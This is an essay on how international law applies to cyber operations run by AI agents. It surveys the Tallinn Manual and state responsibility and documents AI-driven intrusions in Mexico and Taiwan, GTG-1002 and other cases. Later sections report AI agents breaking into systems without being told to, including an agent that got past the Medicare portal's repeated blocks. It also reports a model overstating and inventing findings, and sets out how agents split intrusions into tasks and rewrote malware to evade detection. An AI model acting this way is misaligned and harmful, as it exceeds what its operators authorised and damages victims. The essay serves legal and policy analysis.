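# Military Cyber Doctrine, International Law and Autonomous AI Agents in Cyber Operations

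## The rules for state cyber operations before AI agents

A cyber operation uses code and computer networks to achieve a purpose in or through cyberspace, such as copying a foreign ministry's email or stopping the machines in a factory. Armed forces and intelligence services run these operations, as do contractors and hacker groups with looser ties to a government. No global treaty deals specifically with cyber operations between states. The rules come from general international law, most of it older than the internet, and from about two decades of argument over how that law applies to computers. Since 2025, AI agents have begun to do work that human hackers used to do. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take a series of actions towards a goal, choosing steps nobody specified in advance.

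### The stages of an operation

Most operations begin with reconnaissance, in which the operators gather information about a network before they enter it. They try to find out which of its machines can be reached from the internet, what software those machines run, and which employees might open a forged email. The next step is intrusion, which means gaining access to a computer system without permission, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password. The first machine they enter is seldom the one they want, so they move through the network, collecting more passwords and taking over accounts with wider powers. They often leave themselves a hidden way back in.

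The intruders then pursue their objective. They may steal data or carry out an effects operation, which disrupts, alters or destroys data, systems or what those systems control. Spies and saboteurs do much the same things up to that point, so a defender who finds an intruder halfway through often cannot tell which it is, even though the law treats the two very differently.

An espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 followed this sequence. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a workshop report from a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, reproduces the company's account. The operators first picked the targets. Anthropic's model Claude then looked for vulnerabilities in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected usernames and passwords, created backdoors,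 and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

### Scripts, worms and agents

Cyber operations used software that acts with nobody at the keyboard long before AI agents. A script runs a list of commands in a fixed order. A worm is malware that copies itself and spreads across networks on its own, according to the *Glossary* of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). The best-known worm is Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get into the plant's computers. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) recounts that, once inside, it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers. That made it an autonomous cyber capability, meaning a software tool that carries out tasks in computer networks without real-time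 human control.

An AI agent differs from Stuxnet in how little its users can foresee of what it will do. Tim McFarland, who wrote the chapter on the concept of autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of one type of database. It scans a network, damages any system that matches the description, and otherwise keeps searching. Its developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, although the weapon seems to select them itself. McFarland observes that people tend to speak of autonomy when they have set a system's goal but cannot reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take. The systems that competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016, came close to this kind of autonomy. They chose without human intervention which rivals to attack, which exploits to use and which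 of their own programs to repair.

McFarland argues that even such systems stay under human control, because a computer only executes instructions that people wrote. Autonomy is then a way of exercising control in advance, though McFarland concedes that the control is harder to see in advanced software. The point about written instructions fits AI agents less well than the point about control. An agent's choices come from a model that developers trained on vast amounts of data, and no programmer wrote the instruction to enter one server and skip another. Still, somebody usually sets the goal, supplies the computers and switches the agent on. How much those acts decide in advance varies. In an unordered intrusion, where an AI agent breaks into a system that no person told it to enter, they did not include the decision to break in.

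Autonomy also differs between functions within a single system. An agent might do reconnaissance by itself for days, then wait for a person's approval before it copies a file. It is therefore more useful for a lawyer to establish who chose the goal and the target, who approved each phase, and who could have stopped the operation than to ask whether it "was autonomous".

### Which rules bind states

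The Charter of the United Nations binds all 193 member states. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. States are also subject to customary international law, which consists of rules they follow in practice because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). These rules include the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols also apply during armed conflict. In 2021 a UN working group open to all member states reaffirmed that international law, and the Charter in particular, governs states' use of information technology, so disputes are almost always about how these rules apply.

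None of these rules spells out when a state has to answer for a breach. That is the job of the Articles on State Responsibility, a text that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. States never turned it into a treaty, but courts and governments accept much of it as custom. Under Article 2 a wrongful act has two elements:

- **Attribution:** the conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, counts in law as the conduct of the state.
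- **Breach:** the conduct violates an international obligation of that state.

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A criminal who wipes a foreign hospital's records for ransom does not meet the first condition, because the act is not a state's. A military unit that studies another country's public websites acts for its state but breaks no rule. Article 2 does not itself require intent or damage, though the obligation at stake may. Most tests for attribution concern state organs and people whom a state instructs, directs or controls. A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop and make reparation. Until it does, the wronged state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to push the responsible state to comply.

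The UN cyber norms are voluntary. A UN group of governmental experts agreed on these eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, and states have reaffirmed them since. Under some of them, states should show restraint, for instance towards other countries' critical infrastructure, and under others they should cooperate. A state that ignores a norm owes no reparation unless the same conduct also breaches a binding rule, which it sometimes does.

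Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy suggests in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that many governments see norms as flexible and legal rules as constraints they would rather avoid. The outcome of the UN working group that ended in 2025 is consistent with that preference. The group produced checklists and templates for carrying out the norms but left the law of armed conflict about as unclear as before. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, now continues its work. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws lessons from the norms for future talks on military AI.

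A national position is a state's published view of how international law applies in cyberspace, usually issued by its foreign ministry. These positions fall somewhere between law and politics. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states had published one by October 2026. That is fewer than one in five UN members, and most of the 37 are in the global north.

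The legal weight of such a document is unsettled. Rain Liivoja, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), argues that it serves at a minimum as a supplementary means of interpreting treaties and as *opinio juris*, one of the two elements of customary international law. Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, who discussed the matter with representatives of almost 50 countries, also thinks the positions are more than policy, because they contain legal reasoning. But Mačák wants governments to state what legal effect they intend, and sees a possible role for the International Court of Justice, according to Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*. Too few states have published positions to establish a worldwide custom, but the texts are better evidence of agreement within a bloc. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, describes an analysis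 by two legal researchers, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, that draws a common baseline for NATO's 32 members from the allies' published positions.

### The Tallinn Manual

At the CCDCOE's invitation, a group of professors directed by the US law professor Michael Schmitt wrote down rules for state cyber operations long before most governments did. The first edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), cites as background Stuxnet and the cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. It covers only the gravest operations, those that amount to a use of force or occur in armed conflict. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which nineteen experts wrote and which was published in 2017, added everyday operations below those thresholds, bringing the total to 154 rules.

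Eric Talbot Jensen, a member of both groups, describes the procedure in his 2017 article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Every expert had to agree to each rule. A commentary under the rule explains it and records where the experts disagreed. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. When the commentary acknowledges a view, it is often one that none of the experts held but that they considered legitimate.

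The first group consisted mostly of Western specialists in the law of armed conflict. After criticism of this, the second included members from Thailand, Japan, China and Belarus, as well as specialists in fields such as human rights and space law. The Dutch government then arranged meetings where more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, commented on the draft. The experts were free to disregard these comments.

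The *Tallinn Manual* does not bind any state. According to the CCDCOE's own page on it, the Manual represents only its authors' views, and neither NATO nor the CCDCOE has adopted it. The experts meant to restate the law as it stood in June 2016, not as they thought it ought to become, but it is debatable whether they always succeeded. The senior legal adviser of US Cyber Command rejected the rule on sovereignty within weeks of publication, and even Jensen proposed a different reading of it. The Manual is still influential. When Ukraine recently published its view of which cyber operations count as attacks, it took a position between that of most of the Tallinn experts and a broader reading.

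The Manual contains very little on autonomy, and none of its 154 rule headings mentions it. The glossary, which the CCDCOE has since developed into an online version, defines a few relevant terms. It describes a software agent as a process that performs tasks on behalf of a human user, and notes that such agents can "operate autonomously" or coordinate with one another. Its example is a program that runs searches across websites. The definition of a worm also includes spreading autonomously. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that the Manual recognises this capacity in its definitions but never examines the legal consequences.

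Specialists in autonomous weapons and specialists in cyber operations each left autonomous cyber weapons to the other group. UN talks on autonomous weapons dealt with machines that kill people, and delegates avoided discussing cyber weapons that act autonomously. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons excluded cyber tools because its drafters were short of time and feared complicating a difficult text. In the UN cyber talks, a chair's summary from 2019 noted that autonomous features might make technology less predictable and breed mistrust, but the talks did not take the issue further.

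### A third edition, and a separate manual for AI

The CCDCOE launched the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project in 2021 and planned it to take five years. According to a University of Reading notice at the time, the Manual needed updating because states had begun to take positions on the law. Schmitt is director again, and Marko Milanovic is the other general editor. Like the earlier editions, the new one will not be legally binding. Just Security's *Marko Milanovic* page calls the project "ongoing", and no third edition seems to have appeared, although the five years end in 2026. In September 2026 Liivoja was still citing Tallinn 2.0 for the Manual's position on attacks.

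It is unclear whether the new edition will cover AI. The CCDCOE's call for contributions lists state practice, official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship as the basis for the revision, and does not mention AI. Experts may suggest changes to any rule or commentary, so they could still raise the subject.

Schmitt is also leading a second project, with Sean Watts, that has been about AI from the start. According to the Lieber Institute's page on the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, drafting began in January 2025 and will run into 2027. One section will cover AI-enabled cyber operations, and a workshop in April 2026 discussed state responsibility. Most of the AI questions will probably end up in this manual. But it is a handbook on warfare for commanders and their lawyers. Neither book may well cover an agent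 that breaks into a foreign company in peacetime with no military involved.

### Operators the rules take for granted

Most specialists expect existing law to be adequate for cyber operations that use AI. The report of the November 2025 workshop that fed into the Lieber Manual's cyber section concludes that AI makes operations more evasive, larger and easier to mount, but doesn't change them in a way that would put them outside current law. The argument was that the range of possible effects stays the same. Some participants were less sure, and warned that the technology was moving too fast for settled conclusions.

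That is a good argument about rules based on effects. Shutting down a power station has the same effect whether a person or an agent sends the command. The Tallinn experts' test for a use of force depends on scale and effects, so an operation by an agent can meet it too. Liivoja and Väljataga similarly argue that a state can breach sovereignty by accident through a capability it deployed, because the rule does not refer to intent or knowledge.

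Other rules depend on what people did, knew or judged. Attribution may depend on whether a state instructed someone, and a duty to prevent harm may depend on what a government knew. In war, commanders must judge what an attack can be expected to do to civilians. Liivoja and Väljataga base their whole analysis on the premise that a human decides whether to use a given capability in given circumstances. That premise was safe in 2021. It still holds when an intelligence service picks thirty targets and sets an agent on them, but it is doubtful when the agent picks a thirty-first by itself. This raises the question of which rules require a human to have given the order, known the fact or weighed the risk, and whether those rules can still work when an AI agent took that step.

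## How much human direction there was in documented AI-run operations

A cyber operation involves at least six decisions, and people can make each one themselves or leave it to a model. The decisions are what goal to pursue, such as learning what a foreign ministry knows; what to target; whether to move from one phase to the next, for instance from reconnaissance to intrusion; which techniques to use; how to use the stolen data; and when to stop.

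Choosing a target involves choosing both an organization and which of its machines to enter. An operator may name a water company and leave the choice of machine to the agent. If the agent picks the billing server, the operation is still theft, but if it picks the pump controls, the operation may disrupt the water supply. Human approval also varies in quality, since a person can study the evidence for an hour before letting an agent proceed or can skim a summary and click "approve".

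Headline percentages obscure these differences because they usually measure the share of work the AI did. Most of the work in an intrusion consists of thousands of scans, commands and password tests, while choosing the victim takes only a moment. An agent could therefore do 99 percent of the work in an operation where people made every legally relevant decision.

### GTG-1002, September 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Almost everything public about how the group divided the work between people and Claude comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including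 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to hacking tools that were mostly open source. After a person entered a target, the framework split the job into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and assigned them to several instances of Claude working in parallel. It recorded the results, so a campaign could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct its progress.

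After choosing the target organisations, human operators intervened at three points. They approved the step from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and decided what data to take and keep. The second approval left Claude to work out which credentials opened which systems, so Claude chose most of the machines to target inside each organisation. The operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

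Anthropic gives two examples with times. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing and using an exploit for it, and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, Claude worked in a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. The person approved the final list of data to exfiltrate only after Claude had created a backdoor account and downloaded the query results to a local system.

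Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which is the best-known figure from the case. It based the estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish the calculation. At its peak the activity ran at several operations per second. That speed is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but weak evidence about who made the important decisions.

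Claude's mistakes also kept people involved. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting publicly available information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of the human direction in this case may therefore reflect the model's unreliability more than any wish the operators had to stay in charge.

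Outside specialists describe the same campaign in different terms. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security lab Irregular, accepts Anthropic's account and describes a model that runs most of the intrusion. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, calls the campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack. An article in Just Security goes further and describes an AI system as primarily planning the campaign as well as executing it, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic made the narrower claim that this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

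None of these descriptions adds independent evidence. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, cites a single source for nearly every step in its entry on the campaign. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, but not what the operators said to one another or what other tools they used. It suspects that they handed their access to other teams, whose work it could not follow. It also published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic sells Claude and uses the case to argue for AI in cyber defence. This is not a reason to reject its account, but a second, independent account would be useful.

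### The Mexican government breaches

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an intruder used two companies' models to break into at least nine Mexican government bodies. The Israeli security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials, including scripts and logs of the work with the models. These materials covered both companies' models, so in that respect Gambit saw more of this operation than Anthropic saw of GTG-1002. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report, the intruder took 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million civil records from Mexico City's registry.

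The same summary attributes all this to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* attributes it to a small group. Neither links the breaches to a state.

The operator used Claude Code for the hands-on work and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the data it returned. A program the operator built sent data from 305 tax authority servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 structured reports that the operator could use to guide Claude. Claude generated about 75 percent of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems. Live Science reports that it also refused or questioned some of the requests.

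That 75 percent is not far below the figure for GTG-1002, but the human role was quite different. SOCRadar reports 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The operator took part throughout, asking for explanations of unfamiliar systems and directing what to do next. The operator also decided how to use the results and built a system that forged tax certificates from live government data.

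An intrusion into Monterrey's water and drainage utility complicates this picture. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the intrusion using more than 350 recovered artifacts. The operator had shown no prior interest in industrial systems and asked Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's office network. Claude found a server linking that network to industrial equipment, recognised its function, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then ran a large automated password attack against the server's login page. The attack failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder reached the industrial systems.

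Here Claude identified the most dangerous target in the network. It isn't clear how much the operator contributed to the password attack, because Claude was responding to the operator's prompts and the operator may well have approved the attack. Dragos cautions against reading too much into the case. It has not observed autonomous AI compromising or disrupting industrial systems in real intrusions, and it finds that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities.

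Similar activity continued after February. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked intrusions between April and June 2026 against a Mexican transport organisation and other targets, including federal ministries and water utilities. The attackers ran a series of numbered scripts, each apparently fixing the failure of the last, and hosted a chat interface for several models on their own server. Unit 42 infers from what the attackers left behind that people ran these intrusions and turned to models when they got stuck, which would put this activity near the human-directed end of the range.

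### Taiwan, July 2026

The operation against Taiwan in July 2026 left more to the agents than either of these. The Israeli security company Dream found a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files that the operation had generated, and SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) details Dream's findings. The attackers combined two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once. In twelve waves over about four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 employee accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records.

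Dream was most struck by how the system chose its next step. It scored each possible route by the evidence gathered so far and the estimated chance of meeting an obstacle it could not overcome. Before trying the 85 stolen accounts on other internal systems, it estimated a 99 percent chance of success, and 84 of them worked. When a route failed, it searched the internet for techniques suited to the target's software and used them in the next wave. It also discarded seven findings as false, the kind of checking that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves ten months earlier. Dream's chief strategy officer, a veteran of Israeli military cyber operations, had never seen this much autonomy in an attack on a government, according to *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026).

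Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a July attack from overseas but said that the hackers had combined manual operations with AI agents, as Blanchard and Satter (2026) report for Reuters in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The "confirmed" in SecureWorld's title therefore applies to the attack, not to its full autonomy. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told the same reporters, "There's still a human in there somewhere," meaning that somebody had chosen the victim and set the objective.

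Both accounts may be right. Dream read the agents' workspace, which would show what the agents did but might contain little of what people did elsewhere. The ministry investigated the victims' systems, where it could see manual activity that never passed through the agents. Outsiders cannot check this because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters and the ministry has published only a summary.

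It is also unclear whether the attackers or the AI system decided to go beyond the first targets and scan a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and several energy companies. SecureWorld reports that the system moved on to these by itself. CNA's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, says the attackers expanded their operations. A lawyer would want to know which account is right before saying that anyone chose to target the nuclear safety agency. Dream has not linked the campaign to a state or a named group, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

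### Malware that calls a model

In all of these operations, a model worked from the attackers' side. Some malware instead contacts a model after reaching the victim's computer. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* reports that Google's threat intelligence group found malware that queries a commercial model while running and uses the answers to generate its own code. The developer of such malware knows the requests in advance but may never see the resulting code, whereas ordinary malware carries instructions that its developer can know in full beforehand.

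When malware requests new code from an AI model as it runs, its author still sets the goal and decides where to release it, but gives up some choice of technique. Unless the malware waits for permission, the author also gives up approval of the new code before it runs. The model's provider can interfere if it recognises the requests and cuts off access, which disables any behaviour that depends on the model. Such malware resembles McFarland's imagined weapon with its description of a database, except that the author has left part of the method to be written later.

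### Spies and criminals in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report presents them as the company's most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations are. Two involve espionage.

Anthropic connects the first, GTG-20006, to Russian state espionage and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. They had agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Other automated workflows registered internet domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators mostly adjusted the instructions that drove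 these workflows. But Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision when Claude operated inside victims' networks. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

The second, GTG-10007, was run by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations, and some of their AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock. Thirteen more collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule without human involvement. The operators gave their reconnaissance system categories of target, and it used the findings from each round to expand the target list for the next. They worked more directly once they were inside a network, and concentrated this hands-on work on victims in China. Anthropic notes that the collection matched state intelligence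 priorities, but does not say that a government ran the group.

The cases Anthropic places among the most autonomous involve criminals and a hacktivist, with no known state behind them. One Russian-speaking extortionist ran agents that found and exploited flaws in live systems without supervision, and a campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Criminals may give agents more autonomy because they care less than intelligence services about exposure or hitting the wrong victim. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, and a handful of cases could not establish it.

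Even in these cases, people largely picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a human directed every step, so more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful.

The table sets out who made each decision in the five main cases, as far as the published accounts allow.

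| Operation | Goal | Target | Approval of phases | Technique | Use of results | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | People chose organisations; the model chose most machines | People, at three points | Mostly the model | People, after the model had sorted the data | Anthropic banned accounts |
| Mexico | People | People chose organisations; the model singled out an industrial server | No formal steps reported, but frequent prompts | Shared | People | Not reported |
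| Taiwan | Apparently people | People at first; accounts differ on later targets | Not reported | Mostly agents, with some manual work | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTG-20006 | People | People | None for scheduled jobs; otherwise unclear | Mostly automated workflows that people adjusted | People, with the model organising the data | Anthropic disrupted the activity |
| GTG-10007 | People | People set categories; agents extended the list | None for scheduled collection; otherwise unclear | Agents, with people involved in intrusions | People | Anthropic banned accounts |

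The stopping column is the weakest. None of the accounts describes operators calling off an agent mid-operation, and the only outside party known to have stopped one is the model's supplier. A supplier can't do this when attackers run an open model on their own machines. In Taiwan, the government began issuing warnings on 20 July, after the four days that Dream documented.

### Whether any state operation was fully autonomous

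A common yardstick for the far end of this range comes from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026) defines these agents as AI systems that can run a cyber campaign through all its stages by themselves, with the skill that the best criminal gangs or hackers linked to governments have today. They would work across the whole course of an attack "without meaningful human direction", as the abstract puts it. The report, published in March 2026, treated these agents as a future development and forecast when they might arrive. A later Just Security article by a colleague at the institute describes the skill level as that of "sophisticated criminal groups" and possibly higher, which is an easier standard to meet.

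No documented state operation has met the threshold. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps, and the Russian operators behind GTG-20006 chose the targets. The Taiwan operation comes closest on independence, but the ministry found that people had done some of the work manually, and nobody has established that a state was responsible. Its level of skill is also debatable because the agents exploited predictable passwords and test features left open, though capable human hackers use such weaknesses too.

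Whether an agent qualifies depends on what counts as "meaningful" direction. If choosing a goal and a victim counts, no agent sent against a chosen victim can qualify, however little help it needs afterwards. That would leave mainly intrusions that nobody ordered. If only direction during the operation counts, the Taiwan case might qualify, depending on what the manual work was. The second reading fits the definition better, because the definition describes what a system can do. On that reading, the approvals in GTG-1002 don't prove that Claude needed them, since the operators may have been cautious.

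The documented cases probably understate what current models could do for a state. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and all the intrusions it described used less capable ones. The documented operators also either used a commercial service that was monitored for misuse or left their files where a security company could find them. An intelligence service that ran its own model on its own computers and removed its traces afterwards would not appear in these reports.

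## Intrusions by AI agents that no one ordered

It emerged in 2026 that AI agents from three companies had broken into other organisations' systems during training or testing, without being told to. Most of the victims were companies, but at least one was a government agency, which is why these cases matter for international law.

### Hugging Face, Germany and Anthropic

In the best-known case, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm the breach until five days after Hugging Face had made it public, and that OpenAI has called it the most significant incident of its kind. OpenAI then began searching its records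 of past training and test runs for other incidents.

It was not the first such intrusion. In the spring, a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, but the takeover became public only in September. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists this case and Anthropic's in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude. Google's models hacked other companies in May. Google discovered this in July but kept it from the public until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September (Hashim, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, 2026).

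It is hard to say how common such intrusions are. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). That number may include failed attempts, like one on the website of the US Department of Education. It could also grow, because OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs of OpenAI agents trying to hack websites as early as 6 March and as late as 16 September, two months after the Hugging Face breach.

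### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of public models. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and broke in after the portal repeatedly blocked its requests.

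Inside, it read public and non-public files. OpenAI told ABC News that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). In an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, the company said the agent also read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The test file did no known damage, but by creating it the agent altered a government computer as well as reading from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. When the Australian government announced the breach, it had also found no sign of access to personal information, though its investigation was still under way.

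Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI agents also breached two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. OpenAI considered a fourth incident, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to disclose under its own test because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age reports that an agent tried to get non-public data there. By early October the count had reached at least five federal and state websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a sixth.

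### How Australia found out

Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August. By Stone's (2026) count in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, that was 54 days after the breach, and the company took another 30 to notify anyone in Australia. It did so on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public can report security flaws to Services Australia.

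Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay.

OpenAI had easier ways to tell Australia about the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and a vice president met senior officials on 14 September. Hashim reports that neither seems to have mentioned the breach. Marles later said he did not know what Altman knew at the time. On 16 September OpenAI published several other incidents but left out the Australian one, although its new reporting framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. The two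 sides held their first technical discussion on 22 September.

OpenAI says it wanted to establish the facts first. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised, described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident", and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force.

### What the government said and did

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. In the transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he says that an AI agent had "infiltrated" a government website and calls the situation "obviously unacceptable". He described the agent like a pushy person, saying it "didn't accept no for an answer", but he directed his complaint at OpenAI. He had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and of his disappointment that OpenAI had given notice so late and so casually.

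The government opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Albanese also set up a taskforce under his own department to review the incident and consider new laws, and referred the matter to parliament's joint committee on AI.

In his opening statement, Albanese promised only to seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. But *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) attributed a firm prediction to him, and an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported him as saying that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. On 6 October the government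 was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

The parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney that day. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Kwon said the models had accessed the websites "in ways they were not directed to", and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion had OpenAI not written to it. According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026), Kwon said the company was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and would notify victims immediately in future. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for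 unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models and found none.

All of these measures concern domestic law or the company's conduct. No government appears to have called any of the 2026 incidents a breach of international law or addressed the United States as the responsible state. Albanese could have raised the matter privately when he spoke to President Trump at a dinner in New York, as he had known of the breach for several days. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes a brief, warm conversation, but it appeared the day before the breach was disclosed, so it could hardly have reported a complaint about it.

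This silence is weak evidence of what Australia thinks the law is. A government might say nothing because it sees no wrongful act by a state, because the harm was small, or because the other country is its most important ally. Van Benthem observes that the incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but could come to involve relations between states. Her example is an AI model that a state uses for its own defence and that interferes with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. The victim could then complain to the state that used the model. Whether the United States owed Australia anything for the acts of a private company's agent is a separate question.

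### Why these are neither misuse nor a runaway worm

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That claim needs qualifying, because Claude had carried out much of the hacking of Mexican government bodies months earlier. In Mexico, though, a human operator had decided to steal taxpayers' records and used Claude to do it.

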